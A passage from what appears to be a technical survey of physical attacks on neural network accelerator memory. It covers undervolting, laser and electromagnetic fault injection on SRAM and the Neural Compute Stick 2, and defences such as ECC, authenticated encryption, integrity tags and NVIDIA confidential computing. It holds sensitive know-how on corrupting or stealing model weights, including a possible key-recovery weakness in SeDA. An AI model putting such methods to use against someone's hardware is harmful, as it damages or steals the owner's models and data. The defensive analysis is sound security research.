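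A short dip in the supply voltage, called a glitch, can instead cause a wrong calculation even if every memory cell keeps its bit. Lee and colleagues explain that logic slows down as the voltage drops, so signals can arrive too late, as they do in a worn-out chip. *SNIFF* (2020), a study of stealing models through faults, adds that attackers normally use supply and clock glitches to divert a program's execution rather than to change its data directly.

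The FPGA undervolting tests are clearer evidence about memory, because the researchers lowered only the block RAM's supply voltage and compared the memory's contents with the data they had written. But the read and write circuits inside the blocks may have caused some of the errors. No experiment here shows an attacker sabotaging a commercial neural network accelerator by undervolting its SRAM.

### Flipping a cell with light

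In *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* (2002), Skorobogatov and Anderson showed that light can change individual SRAM bits. They opened the package of a common microcontroller with 68 bytes of SRAM, mounted a second-hand $30 camera flash on a microscope, and focused the light on the memory.

Light with enough energy per photon frees electrons in silicon. In a transistor that is switched off, the freed charge briefly lets current flow, which pulls one side of the cell towards the opposite voltage. If this lasts long enough for the other inverter to switch, the cell stays in its new state after the light is gone.

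Each cell had two sensitive areas. Light on one set the bit to 0 and light on the other set it to 1, so the attacker could choose a bit's value without knowing what it had been. Skorobogatov and Anderson confirmed the changes by reading the memory back, so these faults were definitely in SRAM cells.

They also mapped the whole array by flipping cells one at a time. The array had eight blocks, each holding one bit position of every byte. In an accelerator buffer with that layout, the sign bits of all the INT8 weights would be in one block, and an attacker could target them as a group. On modern chips, a laser spot covers several cells at once, as it does in laser imaging, so hitting a single cell would be difficult.

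Later laser attacks on neural networks did not target SRAM. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 earlier sets of physical fault experiments on neural network hardware. In the laser experiments, attackers either made a microcontroller skip instructions or changed weights as it loaded them from flash memory. Only one of the 17 sets is listed as targeting SRAM, and it used an electromagnetic pulse.

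### Electromagnetic pulses on an SRAM chip

In electromagnetic fault injection, the attacker holds a small coil over the chip and sends a brief, strong current through it. The changing magnetic field induces a voltage in every loop of wiring beneath the coil:

induced voltage = change in magnetic flux through the loop ÷ time taken.

An electromagnetic pulse induces a voltage in the chip that can flip a memory cell, alter data on its way to or from memory, or delay a signal. The pulse passes through plastic packaging, so the attacker does not have to expose the silicon, but it affects a much larger area than a focused laser does.

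In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) applied pulses to a stand-alone 4 MB SRAM chip holding parts of four image classifiers. A single pulse changed 6 to 7.5% of the bits on average. The researchers then copied the damaged weights to an ordinary GPU and ran the networks there to measure accuracy. Nearly all the floating-point models did no better than guessing. An 8-bit VGG-11 kept about 68% accuracy when the damage was in its largest layer, but only 0.15% when it was in the first layers.

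The memory cells may not have caused the errors found in the SRAM chip. Whole rows had changed to the same repeated value, and the damage formed a regular pattern across the addresses and became much rarer after the first 2 MB. The pattern was the same after power cycles and on different days. Breier and colleagues attribute it to the circuits that read and write the memory in bursts, not to random flips in individual cells. The outcome for the model's owner is the same either way, but if they are right, sturdier cells would not prevent these errors.

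### The Neural Compute Stick 2

*Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Bhasin, Jap and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a commercial edge accelerator, the same model that the DeepFreeze team had used. The researchers removed the stick's plastic case and fired bursts of pulses at the chip while it classified handwritten digits. They made about 10 million injections to find suitable settings, then repeated the successful ones 100 times. Of these attempts, 47% had no effect, 32% caused a system error and 21% made the network give a wrong answer. The 21% applies to favourable settings, not to a pulse at a random place and time.

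Some faults turned small negative values in the first fully connected layer into numbers around 2,046. Others changed many values in a convolutional layer by about 1 on average. A corrupted weight, a corrupted activation or a faulty calculation could explain either result. The stick's internal design is secret, and the timing was too imprecise to tell which circuit the pulse had hit.

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, then used single pulses and larger image classifiers. They chose a sensitive spot on the chip and ran 256 trials for each combination of model and timing:

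| Model and timing of the pulse | No effect | Small change in accuracy | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during inference | 57% | under 1% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50, during inference | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11, during inference | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18, while idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50, while idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11, while idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

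In a lasting collapse, accuracy dropped below 5% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. The stick kept returning answers without reporting an error.

The idle trials provide the best evidence that something stored on the device had changed. The pulse arrived a second before inference, so it could not have disturbed a calculation in progress, and a single faulty calculation would not spoil every later image. But the stored item may not have been a weight in SRAM. Kučerák and colleagues could not tell whether the pulse had changed weights in on-chip memory or in the device's DRAM, the program that runs the model, or settings such as scale factors, because the stick offers no way to read its memory back.

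The rates also depend heavily on position. In a scan of 2,750 random points with the device idle, only three pulses caused a clear collapse. All the results come from one stick, and the team did not run an equally long series without pulses for comparison.

In other experiments, the faults more clearly occurred in logic, so the attacks would work even if every SRAM cell kept its bit. Hommes and colleagues disturbed load, store and multiply instructions on a microcontroller and could predictably change the values in its registers. They trained a network to work normally until a fault produced a particular pattern in its activations, which triggered a hidden behaviour. They also list clock glitches that corrupted the multiply-and-add units of an FPGA accelerator.

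### Is there a Rowhammer for SRAM?

The 2024 dissertation *Enabling Efficient and Scalable DRAM Read Disturbance Mitigation via New Experimental Insights* says that densely packed SRAM, like DRAM, suffers from disturbance between cells, although the circuit mechanisms differ. The closest effect described in detail involves cells in the same row. When a chip reads or writes one cell, the wordline also connects the rest of the row to bitlines that are still charging. Dilillo and colleagues call this read equivalent stress, because it affects the other cells much as a read would.

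A simulation of the effect used a 130-nanometre memory with 512 cells per row. One cell had a manufacturing defect, a resistance of 20 million ohms in the path that should keep one side at the supply voltage. Two accesses elsewhere in the row were enough to flip this cell if the chip had just changed its value. If the cell had held the same value for some time, flipping it took 11 accesses.

In a healthy SRAM cell, the pull-up transistor restores the voltage after each access, so damage does not build up as it does in a DRAM cell between refreshes. The SRAM effect also stays within one row, and factory tests can find the defective cells. A healthy but badly mismatched cell might behave like a defective one near its lowest working voltage, but the simulation did not test that. There appears to be no published attack in which a program flips bits in ordinary, healthy SRAM at normal voltage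 just by accessing it repeatedly.

### Protecting buffers and their power supply

Parity protects a buffer with the least overhead, a single check bit per word. This increases the size of a 64-bit word by 1.6%, but parity can't detect an even number of errors. At an error rate of 1% per bit, about 11% of words would contain errors that parity misses. When parity detects an error, the accelerator can replace the word with zeros, which usually harms a network less than a large wrong weight. Reloading the word into the same weak cells at the same voltage would probably produce the same error.

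SECDED needs eight check bits for a 64-bit word, or 12.5% more storage. In *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman (2019) used the error correction built into an FPGA's block RAM to run a neural network below the safe voltage, saving 40% of the memory's power with negligible loss of accuracy. At the VC707's average error rate, only about one word in 1,300 would have two or more errors if they were evenly spread, though clustering makes such words more common. At a bit error rate of 1%, Stutz and colleagues calculate that 13.5% of words would have too many errors to correct. An electromagnetic pulse that changes 6% of the bits would cause more errors than the code could correct.

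*BERRY* (2023) points out that running a calculation twice on the same chip does not expose low-voltage errors, because the weak cells give the same wrong bits each time. Comparing results from two accelerators is more likely to reveal the errors, since the weak cells are in different places, but this doubles the hardware. For the Neural Compute Stick 2, Kučerák and colleagues suggest a check that needs only one accelerator. The host regularly classifies a few test images with known answers and reloads the model if the results change. Each check takes a few inferences and can miss damage that does not affect those images, and any answers since the previous check may already be wrong.

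Training can reduce the damage from bit flips chosen by an attacker as well as random ones. Stutz and colleagues trained a network against an attacker who could flip up to 320 weight bits. Its error rate under attack was 26%, compared with more than 90% for an unprotected network.

Voltage sensors should catch sustained undervolting more easily than a very fast drop like the one in the Chypnosis attack, because they have more time to react. If an accelerator lowers its voltage to save energy, the alarm has to be set below that lower voltage, which leaves a smaller margin for detecting an attack. Breier and colleagues also mention on-chip circuits that detect electromagnetic pulses. Since a pulse may affect only part of a chip, a large accelerator would probably need several of these detectors, which would take up some area and power.

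A fixed lower limit in the voltage regulator would stop malicious software from undervolting the SRAM. The limit would have little effect on a chip that always runs at a safe voltage, but an accelerator that relies on low voltage would lose its energy savings, roughly 30% of SRAM energy in Stutz and colleagues' example. The safe minimum also varies between chips, so the manufacturer has to test each one or set a limit high enough for the weakest. Neither kind of limit stops an attacker who connects an external power supply.

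Skorobogatov and Anderson proposed defending against light attacks with logic that sends each bit over two wires. A high voltage on the first wire and a low one on the second means 1, and the reverse means 0. If a fault makes both wires high, the circuit raises an alarm. This needs extra wiring and a different style of circuit design. A metal shield over the chip is simpler, but an infrared laser can reach the transistors from the back.

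## Encryption, integrity checks and memory clearing

Designers cannot stop DRAM cells from leaking or disturbing one another, but they can use authenticated encryption to make data in external memory unreadable to an attacker and to detect changes to it. Encryption offers much less protection inside the chip, where the accelerator has to decrypt the data before using it.

### How authenticated encryption works

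Most proposed accelerators use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in counter mode. The chip uses a secret key to generate a random-looking string of bits, called a pad, and combines it with the data to produce ciphertext:

ciphertext = data ⊕ pad

pad = AES of (address, version number) under the secret key

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, the same operation that memory scramblers use, so applying the pad again restores the data. Unlike a scrambler, the chip uses a new pad each time it writes a block:

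1. The chip generates a key at start-up and never sends it off the chip.
2. To write a block, the chip increases the block's version number, computes the pad and encrypts the data.
3. It computes a tag, a short value that depends on a secret key, the ciphertext, the address and the version number. It stores the ciphertext and tag in DRAM.
4. To read the block, it computes the pad while the data is on its way, so decryption adds little delay. It also recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the result differs from the stored tag.

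Including the address prevents an attacker from swapping two blocks. The version number prevents a replay attack, in which someone restores an old block and its old tag. It also keeps pads from repeating. If two pieces of data shared a pad, combining their ciphertexts would cancel the pad and reveal where the data differed.

### A stolen copy and a flipped bit

When memory is encrypted, a cold boot attack yields only ciphertext, because the key is kept on the processor and normally disappears when the power goes off. RAMBleed and DeepSteal would also fail, since the cells next to the attacker's would hold ciphertext.

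Encryption without an integrity tag does not prevent damage from bit flips. In counter mode, flipping a bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data, so a flip in a top exponent bit can still ruin a model. As with scrambling, leakage that flips stored bits in only one direction can flip decrypted bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Some other AES modes encrypt each 16-byte block directly instead of using a pad. One flipped bit in the encrypted block then randomizes all 16 bytes on decryption. If the block holds eight bfloat16 weights, about half of them would have the top exponent bit set.

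Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) similarly warn in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that changes to encrypted data in transit can cause silent errors if there is no tag.

With a 64-bit tag, a damaged block has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of passing the check. An attacker who made a million attempts per second would need more than 500,000 years on average to succeed. Three flips in one word can get past SECDED, but an attacker without the key cannot work out which flips would get past a tag. Lin and colleagues' GPUThor paper lists integrity protection for DRAM as a defence that could prevent their attacks.

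An integrity tag cannot repair corrupted data, so the accelerator has to reload the data or stop. Someone who can flip bits can therefore still interrupt the service. Encryption does not hide memory addresses or, as Lee and colleagues note, whether each request is a read or a write, so an observer on the memory bus can still see some of what the accelerator is doing.

### Version numbers from a fixed schedule

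A general-purpose processor cannot predict how often a program will write to each block, so it has to store a version number for every block. Most of these numbers are in DRAM, where an attacker could replace them with older ones. To prevent this, the processor protects them with a tree of tags and keeps the root of the tree on the chip.

In *SeDA*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a memory-protection scheme modelled on Intel's SGX. Each 64-byte block had an 8-byte tag and a 7-byte version number, together adding 23% to the data. These and the integrity tree increased memory traffic by about 30%.

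An accelerator can calculate most version numbers instead of storing them. Weights stay the same during inference, so they can all share one number until the owner loads a new model. The accelerator writes activations on a fixed schedule, so it can calculate how many times it has written each block from its position in the schedule. The third pass through layer 12 for the 1,000th input could use the version number (1000, 12, 3).

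MGX, a 2022 design, generates version numbers from on-chip information, so the chip needs only a few counters. These counters never leave the chip, so an attacker with access only to external memory cannot reset them, and the accelerator does not need an integrity tree. In the *SeDA* simulations, MGX increased traffic by about 12.5%, as expected from adding an 8-byte tag to every 64 bytes.

If the counters return to zero after a restart, the chip has to use a new key, or it will repeat old pads.

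### Tag blocks that do not match tiles

Larger blocks reduce the storage needed for integrity tags. An 8-byte tag adds 12.5% to a 64-byte block but 1.6% to a 512-byte block. However, the accelerator has to read the whole block to check its tag, even if it needs only part of the data.

In image networks, tiles often don't line up with the blocks of values that share an integrity tag, so the accelerator has to read extra values to check the tags. A filter at the edge of one tile also needs some of the values just outside it, so tiles overlap, and the following layer may divide the same data into different tiles. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* gives an example with a 5 by 5 tile and one tag for every two neighbouring values. Each row of five extends over three pairs, so the accelerator reads 30 values and 15 tags to get 25 values.

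That paper proposes Seculor, a method that draws the tag blocks to fit the tiles of both layers. In another of its examples, reading one tile takes:

| Shape of the tag blocks | Values read | Tags read |
|---|---|---|
| The previous layer's tiles | 48 | 2 |
| Thin slices | 24 | 3 |
| Blocks fitted to both layers | 20 | 2 |

Seculor can choose the blocks in advance because the schedule is fixed. For language models whose inputs vary in length, it might have to choose them again while the model is running.

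SeDA and Seculor also combine all the tags in a layer into one by exclusive-or. The tags can be combined in any order, so one layer can write the data in one order and the next can read it in another. Each tag has to include the block's position, or an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the combined tag. The accelerator has to include each block's tag exactly once, because a tag included twice cancels itself out. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* warns that Securator, an earlier design with one tag per layer, can give wrong results when consecutive layers use different tiles.

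With a combined tag, the accelerator detects an error only after it has read the whole layer. Seculor sends decrypted data straight to the arithmetic units and discards the results if the final check fails. Checking this late is reasonable for weights if no unprotected result leaves the chip before the check. It would be dangerous for a GPU's page tables, because an attacker could use a corrupted entry immediately, as in GPUThor's double-flip attack.

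### What the protection costs

Xuan and colleagues simulated 13 networks on two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first TPU and the other on a Samsung phone processor. The table shows how much each form of protection slowed them down:

| Protection | Security data in DRAM | Server accelerator | Phone accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, 64-byte blocks | Tags, version numbers and tree | 22.0% | 21.1% |
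| SGX-style, 512-byte blocks | Tags, version numbers and tree | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | Tags | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | Tags | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| SeDA | One tag per layer | Under 1% | Negligible |

Seculor's results are less encouraging. On the largest accelerator simulated, the paper reports an overhead of 1.61× for AlexNet with Seculor, compared with 7.76× for tile-sized tag blocks. Seculor reduced the running time of three image classifiers by 24%, 51% and 87%, but these reductions are relative to a design protected with tile-sized blocks, not to an unprotected accelerator.

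The two studies are hard to compare because they simulate different chips. Seculor's main test accelerator had only 32 KB of shared on-chip memory, and its AES circuit took 11 clock cycles per 16-byte block. Doubling the memory bandwidth barely helped, because encryption had become the bottleneck.

Encrypting fast memory takes a lot of hardware. An AES engine that processed 16 bytes per cycle at 2 gigahertz would handle 32 GB per second. Rubin would need about 700 such engines to keep up with its HBM, which transfers 22 TB per second.

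Sharing one pad among several 16-byte segments saves hardware but is unsafe. Xuan and colleagues point out that many values in a neural network are zero. An encrypted zero reveals the pad, just as blocks of zeros revealed the DDR4 scrambling keys. An attacker who guesses which ciphertext stands for zero can decrypt everything else that shares the pad.

SeDA tries to avoid this by combining the shared pad with different round keys, which AES derives from the main key. This appears to create another weakness. If two segments contain only zeros, combining their ciphertexts cancels the shared pad and leaves a combination of two round keys. If those round keys are consecutive, an attacker could use the public rules of AES to calculate the main key. A designer could instead use several ordinary AES engines and keep SeDA's savings on tags, but the extra engines would take up more chip area.

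### Encrypting only the important weights

Encrypting only part of the model also saves hardware. According to Xuan and colleagues, a 2021 design called SEAL chooses which data to encrypt by how critical it is and lets the rest bypass the encryption engine.

The unencrypted part can still help a thief, as DeepSteal and DeepFreeze showed with incomplete and damaged copies. Neither study tested a model whose most important weights were missing, so they do not show how much protection SEAL's selection of weights to encrypt would add.

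Encrypting only the sign bits of INT8 weights would not work well. In any weight between −64 and 63, the first two bits match, so a thief could usually guess the encrypted sign bit from the next bit.

An attacker can also tamper with data that has no integrity tag, and protecting only the most sensitive bits did not stop Yao and colleagues' bit search. Tags therefore need to cover all the weights, although encrypting only some of them may discourage copying.

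### What NVIDIA's confidential computing protects

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper-generation H100 GPU to protect customers' data from a cloud provider or anyone who has taken over the host computer. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host processor encrypts. This encryption would protect the host's copy of the weights, which DeepFreeze attacked.

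The virtual machine and the GPU use AES-GCM, a form of counter mode with authentication tags, to encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU decrypts what it receives. Firewalls inside the GPU block the host from accessing the GPU's protected memory. Before sending any data, the customer can check a signed report on the GPU's identity and firmware.

The H100 does not encrypt its HBM. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the H100 by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, explains that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process them. This requirement is a design choice, since a GPU can also decrypt data as it arrives from memory. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts all traffic to its external DRAM. The notes do not mention an integrity tag for this traffic, and their entries for Hopper and the B200 do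 not mention memory encryption.

The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur is less clear. It refers to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but its description of the data flow covers encryption only as data enters and leaves the GPU.

The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the system protects GPU memory and register states but does not specify whether it encrypts HBM. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus, which would protect data in transit but not necessarily data stored in HBM.

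| Product | Link to the CPU | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Plain |
| B200 | Encrypted | Encrypted | No encryption stated |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | One GPU per virtual machine | Traffic encrypted, no tag stated |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Protected, method not stated |

NVIDIA reports that confidential computing achieves up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected system. It also found minimal overhead when it tested a language model on Blackwell. Low overhead is plausible on the H100 because the GPU encrypts only the data that crosses the link to the CPU, not the data in its own memory. Encrypting and tagging all of HBM could add much more overhead.

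### Can memory inside the package be trusted?

The argument for leaving HBM unencrypted is that an attacker cannot easily reach it, because there is no module to remove or exposed memory bus to probe. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, so NVIDIA's confidential computing excludes such attacks from its threat model.

This reasonably addresses bus probing and cold boot attacks that move the memory to another machine, but it does not address disturbance between cells, which needs no physical access. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* demonstrated such disturbance in HBM2 chips in the laboratory.

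Confidential computing also reduces the risk by giving the whole GPU to one virtual machine. No hostile tenant then shares the card, but the customer's own virtual machine might run an untrusted program. The host can also still access an unprotected part of the GPU's memory, and it is unknown whether the host could disturb protected rows from there. The GPUHammer paper left attacks on GPUs in confidential mode to future work.

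When several customers share a GPU, NVIDIA's hardware partitioning can give each one separate memory channels. This should keep one customer's memory rows from being physically next to another's, but it does not protect against bit flips caused within a partition.

Encryption alone would not stop the page-table attacks on GPUs. If the GPU used one key for all its memory, an attacker who redirected a page-table entry to someone else's data could read that data, because the hardware would decrypt it. Integrity tags would let the GPU detect the corrupted entry, provided it checked them before using the entry.

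### Keys and plain data on the chip

An accelerator normally decrypts weights before its arithmetic units multiply them, because computing on encrypted data is far slower. Unencrypted weights and activations therefore pass through SRAM buffers and registers, where attacks on on-chip memory can reach them.

The keys are on the chip too, and a stolen key decrypts any copy of the DRAM made while that key was in use. Decay in the copy would not be a serious problem for an attacker because, in counter mode, one wrong bit of ciphertext corrupts only one bit of the data. The stolen model would contain no more errors than one copied from unencrypted memory.

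NVIDIA's system limits how long a stolen key remains useful by using temporary keys that disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. Gu and colleagues describe a separate permanent key that proves the GPU's identity. This key is burned into the chip during manufacture, and only one security processor can read it.

Volt Boot or laser imaging could in principle expose even a temporary key while the GPU is running. NVIDIA's GPUs block some of the easier ways to read the chip by running only signed firmware and disabling their debugging port in confidential mode. According to the white paper, the system does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks.

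### Clearing memory between users

Refresh also preserves data that a previous user left behind. If a cloud provider reassigns a GPU without clearing it, the next customer may be able to read that data. Lin and colleagues' GPUThor paper cites earlier work in which leftover GPU memory revealed rendered images and the outputs of machine learning models.

Overwriting the memory solves this problem, and at full speed Rubin could overwrite all its HBM in about 13 milliseconds. In confidential mode, the H100 clears its memory and resets its registers and SRAM before the next customer can use the chip.

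If the memory is encrypted, the GPU can instead discard the key, which makes the old data unreadable almost instantly. The GPU must erase every copy of the key for this to work. This method does not work for the H100's HBM, which stores data unencrypted.

Clearing memory at the end of a session stops the next customer from reading leftover data, but an attacker can prevent the clearing by cutting the power first. A device exposed to this attack therefore also has to clear its memory at start-up.

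### Which protection works against which attack

The table assumes that encryption and tags cover all DRAM, including HBM, and that data and keys are in plain form on the chip.

| Mechanism | Encryption | Tags | Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay of DRAM after a power cut | Stops: the copy is unreadable without the key | Does not help: a tag does not hide data | Stops a restart on the same machine, but does not help if the attacker moves the memory |
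| Disturbance that flips bits | Does not help: the flip carries over into the decrypted data | Detects: the tag no longer matches | Does not help: the data is in use |
| Disturbance that reveals bits | Stops: the neighbouring cells hold ciphertext | Does not help: the victim's data does not change | Does not help: the data is in use |
| Held SRAM voltage | Does not help: the SRAM holds plain data and possibly the key | Does not help: the attacker reads the data without changing it | Stops, if hardware clears the SRAM at start-up before the attacker can read it |
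| Imprinting of SRAM | Does not help: plain data wears the cells | Does not help: the data does not change | Stops software from reading the power-on state, but does not remove the imprint |
| Static readout | Does not help: the attacker reads the chip's plain data or key | Does not help: the data does not change | Does not help: the attacker freezes the chip while the data is there |
| Faults from low voltage, pulses or light | Does not help: it does not check for errors | Detects changes in DRAM, but does not help with faults in SRAM or logic | Does not help: the faults happen during use |
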